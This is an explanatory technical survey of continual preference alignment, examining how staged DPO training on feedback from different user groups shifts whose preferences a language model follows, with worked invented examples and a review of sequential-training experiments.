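# Continual preference alignment: updating a language model as feedback from different user groups arrives over time

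## Updating a model as new groups of users send feedback

Continual preference alignment means training a language model on people's preferences in several rounds, as their feedback arrives, instead of once on a fixed collection. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response people picked. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, points out that the standard procedure assumes one pass over a static dataset. Including later preferences requires running the whole procedure again. Training the existing model further on only the new feedback is quicker, but it can damage what the model learned from earlier users.

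Suppose a company trains an assistant on the choices of raters in the United States. Later, it opens the product in India and starts receiving choices from raters there. Then a hospital network signs up, and its doctors start sending theirs. Each of these is a group, meaning a set of people whose choices follow a shared pattern. The company wants its one model to suit all three groups.

There is decent evidence that user groups differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. Their dataset holds 233,319 choices by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took answers to an international values survey from 500 people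 in five countries and found that a simple classifier could identify a person's country 89.4% of the time, against 20% by guessing. Country is still a coarse grouping, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people and found wide variation within every country. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate 21 models. One model fell seven places in the ranking among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. Some of that movement is probably noise, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a good deal.

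The doctors' data come from platforms that admit only clinicians. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 choices between responses to clinicians' own questions. Of the 153 choices that came with a reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports 26,804 blinded choices by more than 736 clinicians and concludes that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to clinical safety. So a model can fit a group's choices well and still serve the group badly, and this limit applies to all the measures below.

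### How comparisons train a model

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the person preferred, and the response $y_l$ that the person rejected. To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about where people's choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

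The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $r^*$ gives each response a hidden score, called a reward, for how good it is as an answer to the prompt. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of zero, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time with a gap of one, and about 88% with a gap of two.

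One route from here to a trained model has two steps. The developer first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable weights $\phi$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons in dataset $D$. The loss is small when preferred responses score well above rejected ones. The language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, goes by the name of policy and has the symbol $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. In the second step the developer adjusts $\theta$, normally by reinforcement learning, to solve

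$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. It is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward responses that were absent from the reward model's training data and are scored incorrectly, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

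Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the problem above,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

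$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The step is larger the more wrongly the policy ranks the pair, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change the policy.

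These formulas don't include a variable for who made each comparison. They treat $D$ as draws from a single $p^*$, which is a fair simplification for one homogeneous pool of raters but doesn't hold for the company with three groups.

### The same training in stages

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, state the staged problem in a form that most later work shares. Datasets $D_1, D_2, \dots$ arrive in order. Training starts from an initial policy $\pi_0$, and stage $t$ starts from the policy of the stage before and trains on the new data:

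$$\pi_0 \xrightarrow{\ D_1\ } \pi_1 \xrightarrow{\ D_2\ } \pi_2 \xrightarrow{\ D_3\ } \cdots$$

The policy $\pi_t$ should fit all of $D_1,\dots,D_t$, but at stage $t$ the developer may no longer have the earlier datasets. The developer may have kept a sample of them. Zhang, Gui and colleagues, for example, store 1% of past data and mix it into each new round. When only the previous policy remains, many methods add a loss term that keeps the new policy close to its predecessors.

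DPO also requires choosing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at each stage. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and uses the model from the start of the stage. This choice affects how much each dataset influences the final model. As in much of the experimental work in this area, the paper's two stages use different training objectives, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness, rather than feedback from different groups of people. Objectives like these can be compatible in a way that two groups' opposite tastes cannot. In the paper's helpfulness and harmlessness data, fewer than 1% of prompts occur in both sets, and no pair has opposite labels. Results from training on different objectives may therefore be a poor guide to what happens between groups that judge the same responses differently.

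Online alignment is a similar but easier problem, in which the developer also collects comparisons in rounds and updates the policy after each one. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes online DPO, in which each round draws a prompt from a fixed distribution, obtains one label for a pair of responses, and takes one gradient step. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) assumes the same Bradley–Terry preferences whether the data come all at once or in rounds. The responses being compared change as the policy learns, but the preferences behind the labels stay the same. If the policy after round 100 misjudges a comparison from round 1, the error comes from poor learning, and more data from the same source can correct it. More data from a different group may make it worse.

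What a model can learn from a new group also depends on the responses the group is asked to compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that in 60–80% of cases, a set of four ordinary model responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. If the company draws its candidate responses from a policy already trained on secular replies, raters in India who would have preferred a religious reply cannot choose one, and their comparisons will understate the difference between the groups.

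People judge a staged update against joint retraining, which goes back to $\pi_0$ and trains on $D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_t$ together. Because the model learns from all groups at once, later training doesn't overwrite what it learned from any of them. Zhang, Gui and colleagues write that compute, time and data privacy may rule out joint retraining, and Chen and colleagues add the burden of storing old samples. Compute seems the weakest of these reasons for DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples from the policy during training, so a developer who still has every comparison can often afford to retrain. But if the company had to delete the American raters' comparisons when their consent expired, it couldn't do joint retraining however much it spent.

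Joint retraining is also an imperfect standard. It gives a five-year-old comparison the same weight as one from yesterday, and it compromises between groups that disagree. If one group prefers the religious reply 80% of the time and another group of the same size prefers it 20% of the time, the single Bradley–Terry model that best fits the pooled data scores the two replies equally, which matches neither group's preferences.

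### Three ways the feedback can change

The company's stream changed because new groups arrived. It could also change because existing groups send comparisons in different proportions, or because the members of one group change their minds. People often put all of this under the heading of preference drift. The distinction is clearer in a formula that Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use for a population made up of separate groups, here with a subscript $t$ for time:

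$$P_t(y\mid x) = \sum_g w_{t,g}\,P_{t,g}(y\mid x)$$

The share of all choices that go to response $y$ is $P_t(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_{t,g}P_{t,g}(y\mid x)$, where $w_{t,g}$ is the share of the comparisons that comes from group $g$ and $P_{t,g}(y\mid x)$ is how often that group picks $y$. A new group adds a term to the sum, a shift in the mix of groups changes the weights $w_{t,g}$, and a change in a group's preferences changes $P_{t,g}$.

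From the pooled data alone one cannot tell which has happened. In the following invented example, the share of raters who choose the religious reply falls from 50% to 35% in each case:

| | Share of comparisons | How often each group picks the religious reply | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 80%, B 20% | 50% |
| Group C arrives | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | A 80%, B 20%, C 5% | 35% |
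| The mix shifts | A 1/4, B 3/4 | A 80%, B 20% | 35% |
| A changes its mind | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 50%, B 20% | 35% |

The right response differs, though. In the last row, the model should adapt to group A's new preferences. In the two rows above it, A's preferences haven't changed, so a model that drifts towards secular replies for everyone no longer gives A the replies it wants.

Group labels on the comparisons would make it possible to tell when a new group has arrived or the mix of groups has changed. Showing that a group has changed its mind is harder, because people are inconsistent even when nothing has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who judged 75 comparisons a second time chose the same side in 68% of them, and in 58.6% of those where the first verdict had been only "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in the PRISM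 data in which a rater gave identical content clearly different scores. In 57% of these cases, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference, and in another 32% the rater could reasonably have judged by either of two standards. Only one case was a genuine preference that had changed. These samples are small, but they make it risky to infer a change of mind from a few reversed choices. A sounder design is to ask the same people about the same things for months, as in *HorizonBench* (2026), whose participants rated the same 52 items in each of seven surveys.

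### Why an earlier group may end up worse off

Suppose the company tests its model after training it on the doctors' feedback and finds that it matches the American raters' choices less often than before. At least three things could explain the drop.

The model may have lost behavior that it could have kept. The Americans liked short paragraphs and a warm tone when a user was upset. The doctors never objected to either, but training on their comparisons about drug doses happened to disturb both. Such losses can be avoided at least some of the time. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each, and the earlier ones stayed strong while it learned the later ones. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose preferences that were compatible with each other.

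The groups may also truly conflict. If Americans mostly want the secular reply to the message about a loss and Indian raters mostly want the religious one, a policy that receives only the message must disappoint some of them, and training determines which. Chen and colleagues criticize the literature for conflating this problem with forgetting, and say most current methods address only forgetting. In the American sample of Kirk and colleagues, the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice against three random rivals. This shows that participants disagreed about the models on offer, but not how common real conflicts are, because a single policy might have pleased more of them, particularly one that infers from the conversation who the user is.

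The remaining possibility is that the old preference is out of date. The American comparisons may be two years old, and the people who made them may now choose differently. In that case the drop comes from an outdated test, and the group is no worse off. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often interests change. Of its 1,554 long-running records of what users engaged with, 13% showed an interest fading and 8% showed a new one emerging. These figures apply only loosely here, because engaging with a topic is different from preferring one response to another.

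Only the avoidable loss is clearly a training defect. When preferences conflict, the developer has to decide whose should prevail or train a model that treats users differently. When a preference is out of date, the model should stop following it. A developer can often tell these cases apart. If retraining on the old and new data together restores the Americans' score without lowering anyone else's, the loss was avoidable. If it can raise their score only by lowering the Indian raters' score, conflict is the more likely explanation, though a model too small to learn both sets of preferences would give the same result. If new comparisons from the same American raters agree with the updated model, the old test was out of date. The first two checks require the old data, which the developer may not have.

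### Measuring the loss

The basic quantity is accuracy: of the comparisons from one group that the developer kept out of training, the share in which the policy favours the response the person preferred. Bhandari and colleagues use a relative version. For each comparison they compute a margin,

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

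which is positive when the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ does. Their accuracy is the share of comparisons with a positive margin, with ties counting half, so the base model scores 50% by construction. They keep $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ fixed at every stage, even though the reference policy in training moves, because otherwise scores from different stages would not be on the same scale.

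Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on group $j$ after stage $k$. Here is an invented run with three groups, in per cent:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 70 | – | – | 70.0 |
| After stage 2 | 64 | 71 | – | 67.5 |
| After stage 3 | 58 | 69 | 72 | 66.3 |

The final average is $(58+69+72)/3 = 66.3$. Forgetting, as Zhang, Gui and colleagues define it, is a group's best earlier accuracy minus its current one, averaged over all groups but the newest:

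$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\Big(\max_{j\le i<k} a_{i,j} - a_{k,j}\Big)$$

Group A has lost 12 points and group B 2, so mean forgetting is 7. Another reported measure is backward transfer, the average of $a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}$ over the same groups, which is each group's current accuracy minus its accuracy straight after its own stage. It is −7 here, and would be positive if later training had helped the earlier groups. The worst-group score is the lowest number in the last row, 58.

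The average falls only from 70.0 to 66.3, which hides group A's drop from 70 to 58. A run that ended with A at 66, B at 66 and C at 67 would have the same final average, with no group below 66. Weighting by traffic can hide A's drop even more. If C sends 80% of the prompts and A and B send 10% each, the weighted average is 70.3, and the company's dashboard shows a slight improvement since launch. Mean forgetting is more informative than the average, but it still dilutes A's large loss with B's small one.

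Good average results can hide worse results for one group. In one simulation that Kirk and colleagues ran on real data, when 100 white participants chose the model, the population as a whole did at least as well as when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants did worse. Wu and Bodhwani construct an extreme case in which two equal-sized groups pick an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

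With 500 test comparisons per group, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so B's loss might be due to chance, but A's is far too large for that. Inconsistent raters also limit how accurate a model can be. If raters repeat their own choice only 68% of the time, and the two occasions are independent, even a perfect model of those raters would match at most about 80% of their choices. The usable range is then from 50%, a coin toss, to about 80%, and a fall from 70% to 58% is about 40% of that range.

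All of this assumes the company still has A's test comparisons. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluation data from earlier stages may be gone or may no longer resemble current use. If the company deleted A's test comparisons along with the training data, the table has no column A, the final average becomes 70.5, and forgetting becomes 2 points.

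## Theory: how the update rule divides influence between groups

Suppose the company trains first on comparisons from its American raters (group A) and then on those from its Indian raters (group B). How much influence group A keeps depends on the reference policy used in the second stage. The effect is easiest to calculate in an ideal case, where each group supplies unlimited comparisons, the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to any prompt, and the comparisons cover every relevant pair of responses.

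### Where two stages of DPO end up

Take one prompt with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $p_g$ be the probability that a member of group $g$ prefers $y_1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the group's two rewards is the log-odds of that choice:

$$\Delta_g = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}$$

Write $L(\pi) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}$ for the policy's own log-odds. DPO reaches its lowest loss when the policy's departure from the reference, scaled by $\beta$, equals the group's reward gap:

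$$\beta\,\big[L(\pi) - L(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] = \Delta_g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(\pi) = L(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{\Delta_g}{\beta}$$

Stage 1 uses the base model $\pi_0$ as its reference, so it ends at $L(\pi_1) = L(\pi_0) + \Delta_A/\beta$. Stage 2 can use either $\pi_1$ (a moving reference) or $\pi_0$ again (a fixed one):

$$\text{moving: } L(\pi_2) = L(\pi_0) + \frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{fixed: } L(\pi_2) = L(\pi_0) + \frac{\Delta_B}{\beta}$$

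The two groups' rewards add with the moving reference, but group A's reward drops out with the fixed one, even though stage 2 starts from $\pi_1$. This is because the loss on these pairs has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point if it runs to convergence. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains image-describing models on easy, medium and hard comparisons in turn, derives the moving-reference result for any number of stages: $\pi_N \propto \pi_0 \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_t r_t\big)$.

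Now let $\beta = 1$ and suppose the base model gives the two responses equal probability. Group A prefers response 1 with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), and group B prefers it with probability 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7). Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds. All figures for this example, including those below, are calculated from an invented case, not measured.

| Training | Odds of response 1 | Final probability, out of the two |
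|---|---|---|
| A only | 4 | 0.80 |
| A, then B, moving reference | 4 × 3/7 | 0.63 |
| A, then B, fixed reference | 3/7 | 0.30 |
| A and B pooled equally | 0.55/0.45 | 0.55 |
| A, then three stages of B, moving reference | 4 × (3/7)³ | 0.24 |

With a moving reference, a group's influence grows with the number of stages it gets. The number of comparisons matters only for estimating $p_g$. If the company trains on one quarter's Indian feedback in a single stage, the policy ends at 0.63. If it splits the same feedback into three monthly stages, the policy ends at 0.24. An engineer who changes the update schedule therefore changes whose preferences the model follows, probably without meaning to. Each stage contributes $\Delta_g/\beta$, so raising $\beta$ in proportion to the number of stages corrects for this. For example, three stages at $\beta = 3$ have the same total effect as one at $\beta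 = 1$.

When groups agree, adding their rewards also makes the model's preference stronger than theirs. If both groups preferred response 1 with probability 0.8, joint retraining would give a probability of 0.80, but two stages with a moving reference would give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The divergence penalty measures distance only from the latest policy, so it restarts from zero at every stage. The image-description paper counts this as an advantage, but it means that nothing in the later stages holds the model near the base, and its distance from the base can keep growing.

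A smaller $\beta$ makes all these differences larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same two groups leave the policy's probability above 0.99 with the moving reference and below 0.001 with the fixed one, while equal pooling gives 0.88. A moderate disagreement between groups can therefore make the model nearly certain to give one reply or the other, depending on the reference.

### Replay changes the weights

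Replay means mixing stored comparisons from earlier stages into the data of a new stage. Its effect in the ideal case follows from a result of Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, who show that one model fitted to pooled comparisons recovers the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. If a fraction $\rho$ of the stage 2 data comes from group A, training behaves as if there were a single group with

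$$p = \rho\,p_A + (1-\rho)\,p_B$$

With the fixed reference, 10% replay moves the policy from 0.30 to 0.35, and 50% replay moves it to 0.55, the same value as equal pooling. On a pair that both groups rated, replay acts as a voting weight, so it restores group A's preference only if the developer gives A most of the weight.

For pairs that only group A rated, however, all the data come from A, so in the ideal case even 1% replay fully restores A's 0.80. A small store of old comparisons can therefore greatly reduce avoidable forgetting, but it can do very little about conflict between the groups.

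Combining replay with a moving reference counts group A twice, once through the reference and once through the stored comparisons. The policy ends at 0.68 with 10% replay and at 0.83 with 50%, which favours response 1 more than group A does.

The same weighting appears when groups train at the same time without sharing their data. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analyses a setup in which each client trains on its own comparisons and a server averages the results, typically in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a small hospital would have little influence. Reference policies also cause a problem here, which Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, call "reference drift": clients measure departure from different references, which makes their losses incompatible. They propose resetting all the references at once.

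### When the model can tell which group it is serving

Suppose the policy receives a label for the user's group as well as the prompt. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this by merging the group's name or description with the prompt. The prompt with label A and the prompt with label B are then different inputs, so a policy free to take any value can give 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second, as each group wants. Stage 2 contains no inputs with label A, so in the ideal case it does not change group A's replies, whichever reference it uses.

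If nothing in the input identifies the user's group, the policy has one probability $q$ for both groups. Group A's loss is lowest at $q = 0.8$ and group B's at $q = 0.3$. Between those values, any change in $q$ that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. Adding replay, penalizing departures from the old policy, or changing the reference policy can only change where in that range $q$ ends up. Separate weights for each group don't help either unless the system has a way to identify which set to use.

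A policy that favours response 1 matches 80% of A's choices and 30% of B's, an average of 55% for groups of equal size. One that favours response 2 averages 45%. A policy that knows the user's group matches 80% and 70%, an average of 75%. Not knowing the group therefore lowers the best average by 20 points, even for a policy with perfect memory of both datasets.

Most real cases probably fall in between. A user who writes about a loss may mention a church or a funeral custom. If such a clue identifies the group correctly 90% of the time and the groups are of equal size, pooled training gives 0.75 when the clue points to A and 0.35 when it points to B, which is most of the way to the labelled result.

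When feedback has no group labels, a developer can try to infer them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between guessing each rater's hidden type and training a policy for each type. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) object that one such method is complex and lacks guarantees, and that the types cannot be identified from the data without extra assumptions. Even if the inference succeeds, the system must still recognise a new user's type when they write a prompt.

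### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

With more than two responses, pooling has less obvious effects. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a single reward model learns when the choices depend on something it cannot see, such as who the rater was. They assume unlimited comparisons between uniformly random pairs, and a model free to give any response any score. They prove that the learned scores rank the responses by Borda count,

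$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of all raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. A response's Borda count is thus the average rate at which it beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users are high-income and each loses 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each low-income user gains 20. Mentioning it gives an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training teaches the chatbot to do that.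 The comparisons would be the same if low-income users gained only 2 units, though mentioning the grant would then produce an average loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no amount of such data identifies the average benefit. They also show that the Borda ranking and the average agree if, roughly, the hidden differences between raters have the same distribution for every response.

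Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so the strength of a group's preference can be estimated from its choice rate. This doesn't work when data from different groups is pooled anonymously. A pooled rate of 55% could come from two equal groups at 80% and 30%, with an average reward gap of 0.27, or from two at 99% and 11%, with an average gap of 1.25. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average reward under any continuous model of choice.

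They also show that the Borda ranking depends on which responses the raters happened to see. In one of their examples, two groups disagree strongly about responses 1 and 2, and a third response rarely appears. Raising the third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% makes DPO switch from response 2 to response 1, even with infinite data. They then estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 306 of them and the top choice in 136. This complicates staged training, where new candidate responses often come from the latest policy, so the mix of alternatives shifts from stage to stage. Joint retraining on the accumulated comparisons may then rank responses differently even if no one's preferences have changed.

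Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average of the groups' rewards. Under the two-stage formula, DPO with a moving reference adds those rewards, so the policy ends at that optimum (0.57 in the running example) as long as each stage contains exactly one group and the developer doubles $\beta$ to allow for two stages. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the stage boundaries supply the group information that pooled data lack. However, the method treats more consistent preferences as stronger ones. If doctors agree 99% of the time on a point, their reward gap is 4.6, against 1.4 for a group that agrees 80% of the time, whether or not the point matters more to the doctors.

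Even a little information about raters helps a company that pools their feedback. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which two comparisons came from the same person is enough to partly correct DPO. If every user type labels every pair, a loss exists that finds the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any such loss must discard the pairs on which types disagree. When they tested the loss on an 8-billion-parameter model with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text, the policy's agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%, a modest gain given that every type must label every pair.

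### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer might decide that neither the sum nor the average is fair and aim to protect whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate this with a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of a group's own best policy. The bound grows with the distinctness of the group's preferences and with $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population, so a small and unusual group fares worst. Their alternative fits a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then solves

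$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Ramesh and colleagues skip the reward models and minimise the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it samples a preference comparison, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and scales the policy update by that group's weight. Groups with a high accumulated loss therefore have more influence on the policy. The paper acknowledges that this can be overly conservative and lower average performance, and it also explores a compromise between optimizing for the worst case and for the average.

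Shirali and colleagues object to taking the minimum of the groups' rewards because comparisons reveal only the differences between the rewards a group assigns to different responses. Adding 10 to every reward of group A changes none of A's predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off, and therefore the policy. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this problem. They accept that the choice is partly political and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

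The group-loss version avoids the objection because the DPO loss depends only on gaps, but the group with the highest loss may simply be the one with the noisiest raters. In the running example, group B's raters are less consistent than group A's, so their loss would be higher even under a policy made for them alone. If the policy cannot see group membership, the method stops at a probability of 0.50, where the two groups' losses are equal. If each group's loss is instead measured relative to its loss under its own best policy, the balance point is about 0.55.

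Both methods need information about a group that has stopped sending data. The algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues needs labelled comparisons from every group throughout training. If the company has deleted group A's comparisons, A's loss never enters the maximum, and the algorithm protects only the worst-served of the remaining groups. Separate reward models work better in this case if the terms of deletion allow the company to keep group A's model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) goes further, describing a method that stores a small reward model for each person. These models vote on candidate responses under a rule the developer chooses openly, so earlier raters can still influence the choice without sending new data. However, a stored model doesn't reflect later changes in a person's views, and it may score new kinds of response badly.

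### What the ideal case cannot predict

The formulas above apply to pairs that the new group rated. Ideally, the model's replies to prompts that group B never rated stay as they were after stage 1, because B's data has no bearing on them. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update for one can disturb another. Bhandari and colleagues found that training on helpfulness lowered the margins on earlier harmlessness comparisons, although the two sets share almost no prompts. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy may not prevent this. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that the penalty normally covers only inputs from the new task, so it protects the old task only if the two sets of inputs are close. The paper proves that keeping the policies close on the old task's text limits forgetting,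 but doing so requires inputs from that task.

Real training also stops early. At the start of stage 2 the policy is at 0.80 under either reference, and the pull towards group B, measured on the policy's log-odds, is 0.5 with the fixed reference and 0.2 with the moving one. If training covers half the distance in log-odds, the policies are at 0.57 and 0.72, much closer together than the final 0.30 and 0.63. When each pair has only one verdict, the DPO loss on that verdict has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and what it learns from similar pairs, as well as on how often the group prefers the response. Jiang analyses limited training for a simplified policy and clients that train in parallel, and finds that differences between clients and out-of-date copies of the model both slow convergence, and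 that no algorithm of this kind can remove the dependence on client differences.

With a moving reference, the groups' contributions are summed, so in the ideal case training on A then B gives the same policy as training on B then A. However, the image-description model made more errors when it was trained on the hard comparisons first. With a fixed reference, the formula implies that the last group alone determines the result on the pairs it rated, but if training stops early, earlier groups keep some influence on those pairs.

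## Sequential training experiments: what happens to earlier preferences

The ideal-case formulas don't show how much a real network loses on comparisons that aren't in the second stage's training data. Bhandari and colleagues measured this directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO on one objective and then on another, and tested it on both objectives after each stage. The stages differed by objective, such as helpfulness or honesty, rather than by user group.

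### Eight two-stage runs

The experiment uses four datasets with two objectives each and trains on each pair of objectives in both orders, making eight runs. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness comparisons pair a refusal with a clearly unsafe reply, which makes them much easier to learn. HelpSteer2 provides comparisons for verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback for instruction-following and honesty, two objectives that tend to favour the same responses.

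Each stage made one pass over 1,878 to 9,000 comparisons, with $\beta = 0.3$ and a moving reference. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights (about 1% of the model's total). Margins and accuracies are relative to the base model, which has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

The largest loss was in HH-RLHF. After the model had learned helpfulness, harmlessness training cut its helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228, a fall of 68.8%, and its helpfulness accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4%. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. Both accuracies stayed above the base model's 50%. In HelpSteer2, the verbosity margin fell by 6.7% and the coherence margin by 22.2%. In UltraFeedback, neither order caused a loss. Honesty training raised the instruction-following margin from 8.2 to 15.1, and instruction-following training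 raised the honesty margin from 5.3 to 13.1.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to interpret. Harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training. When harmlessness training came second, the helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230, but helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The margin is an average, so large gains on some comparisons raised it even though a larger number fell below zero. Bhandari and colleagues treat accuracy as the clearer evidence here and count the run as a loss of helpfulness.

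The paper doesn't compare any of this with joint retraining, so it can't show how much of the HH-RLHF loss was avoidable.

### Does the second objective do the same damage on its own?

Each objective comes first in one of the two orders, so the paper's figures also show how training the base model on one objective affects the other. Bhandari and colleagues don't compare these figures with the sequential ones, but doing so can help test whether forgetting means erasing something the model learned in stage 1. If it does, training on the second objective should not harm performance on the first in a model that skipped stage 1.

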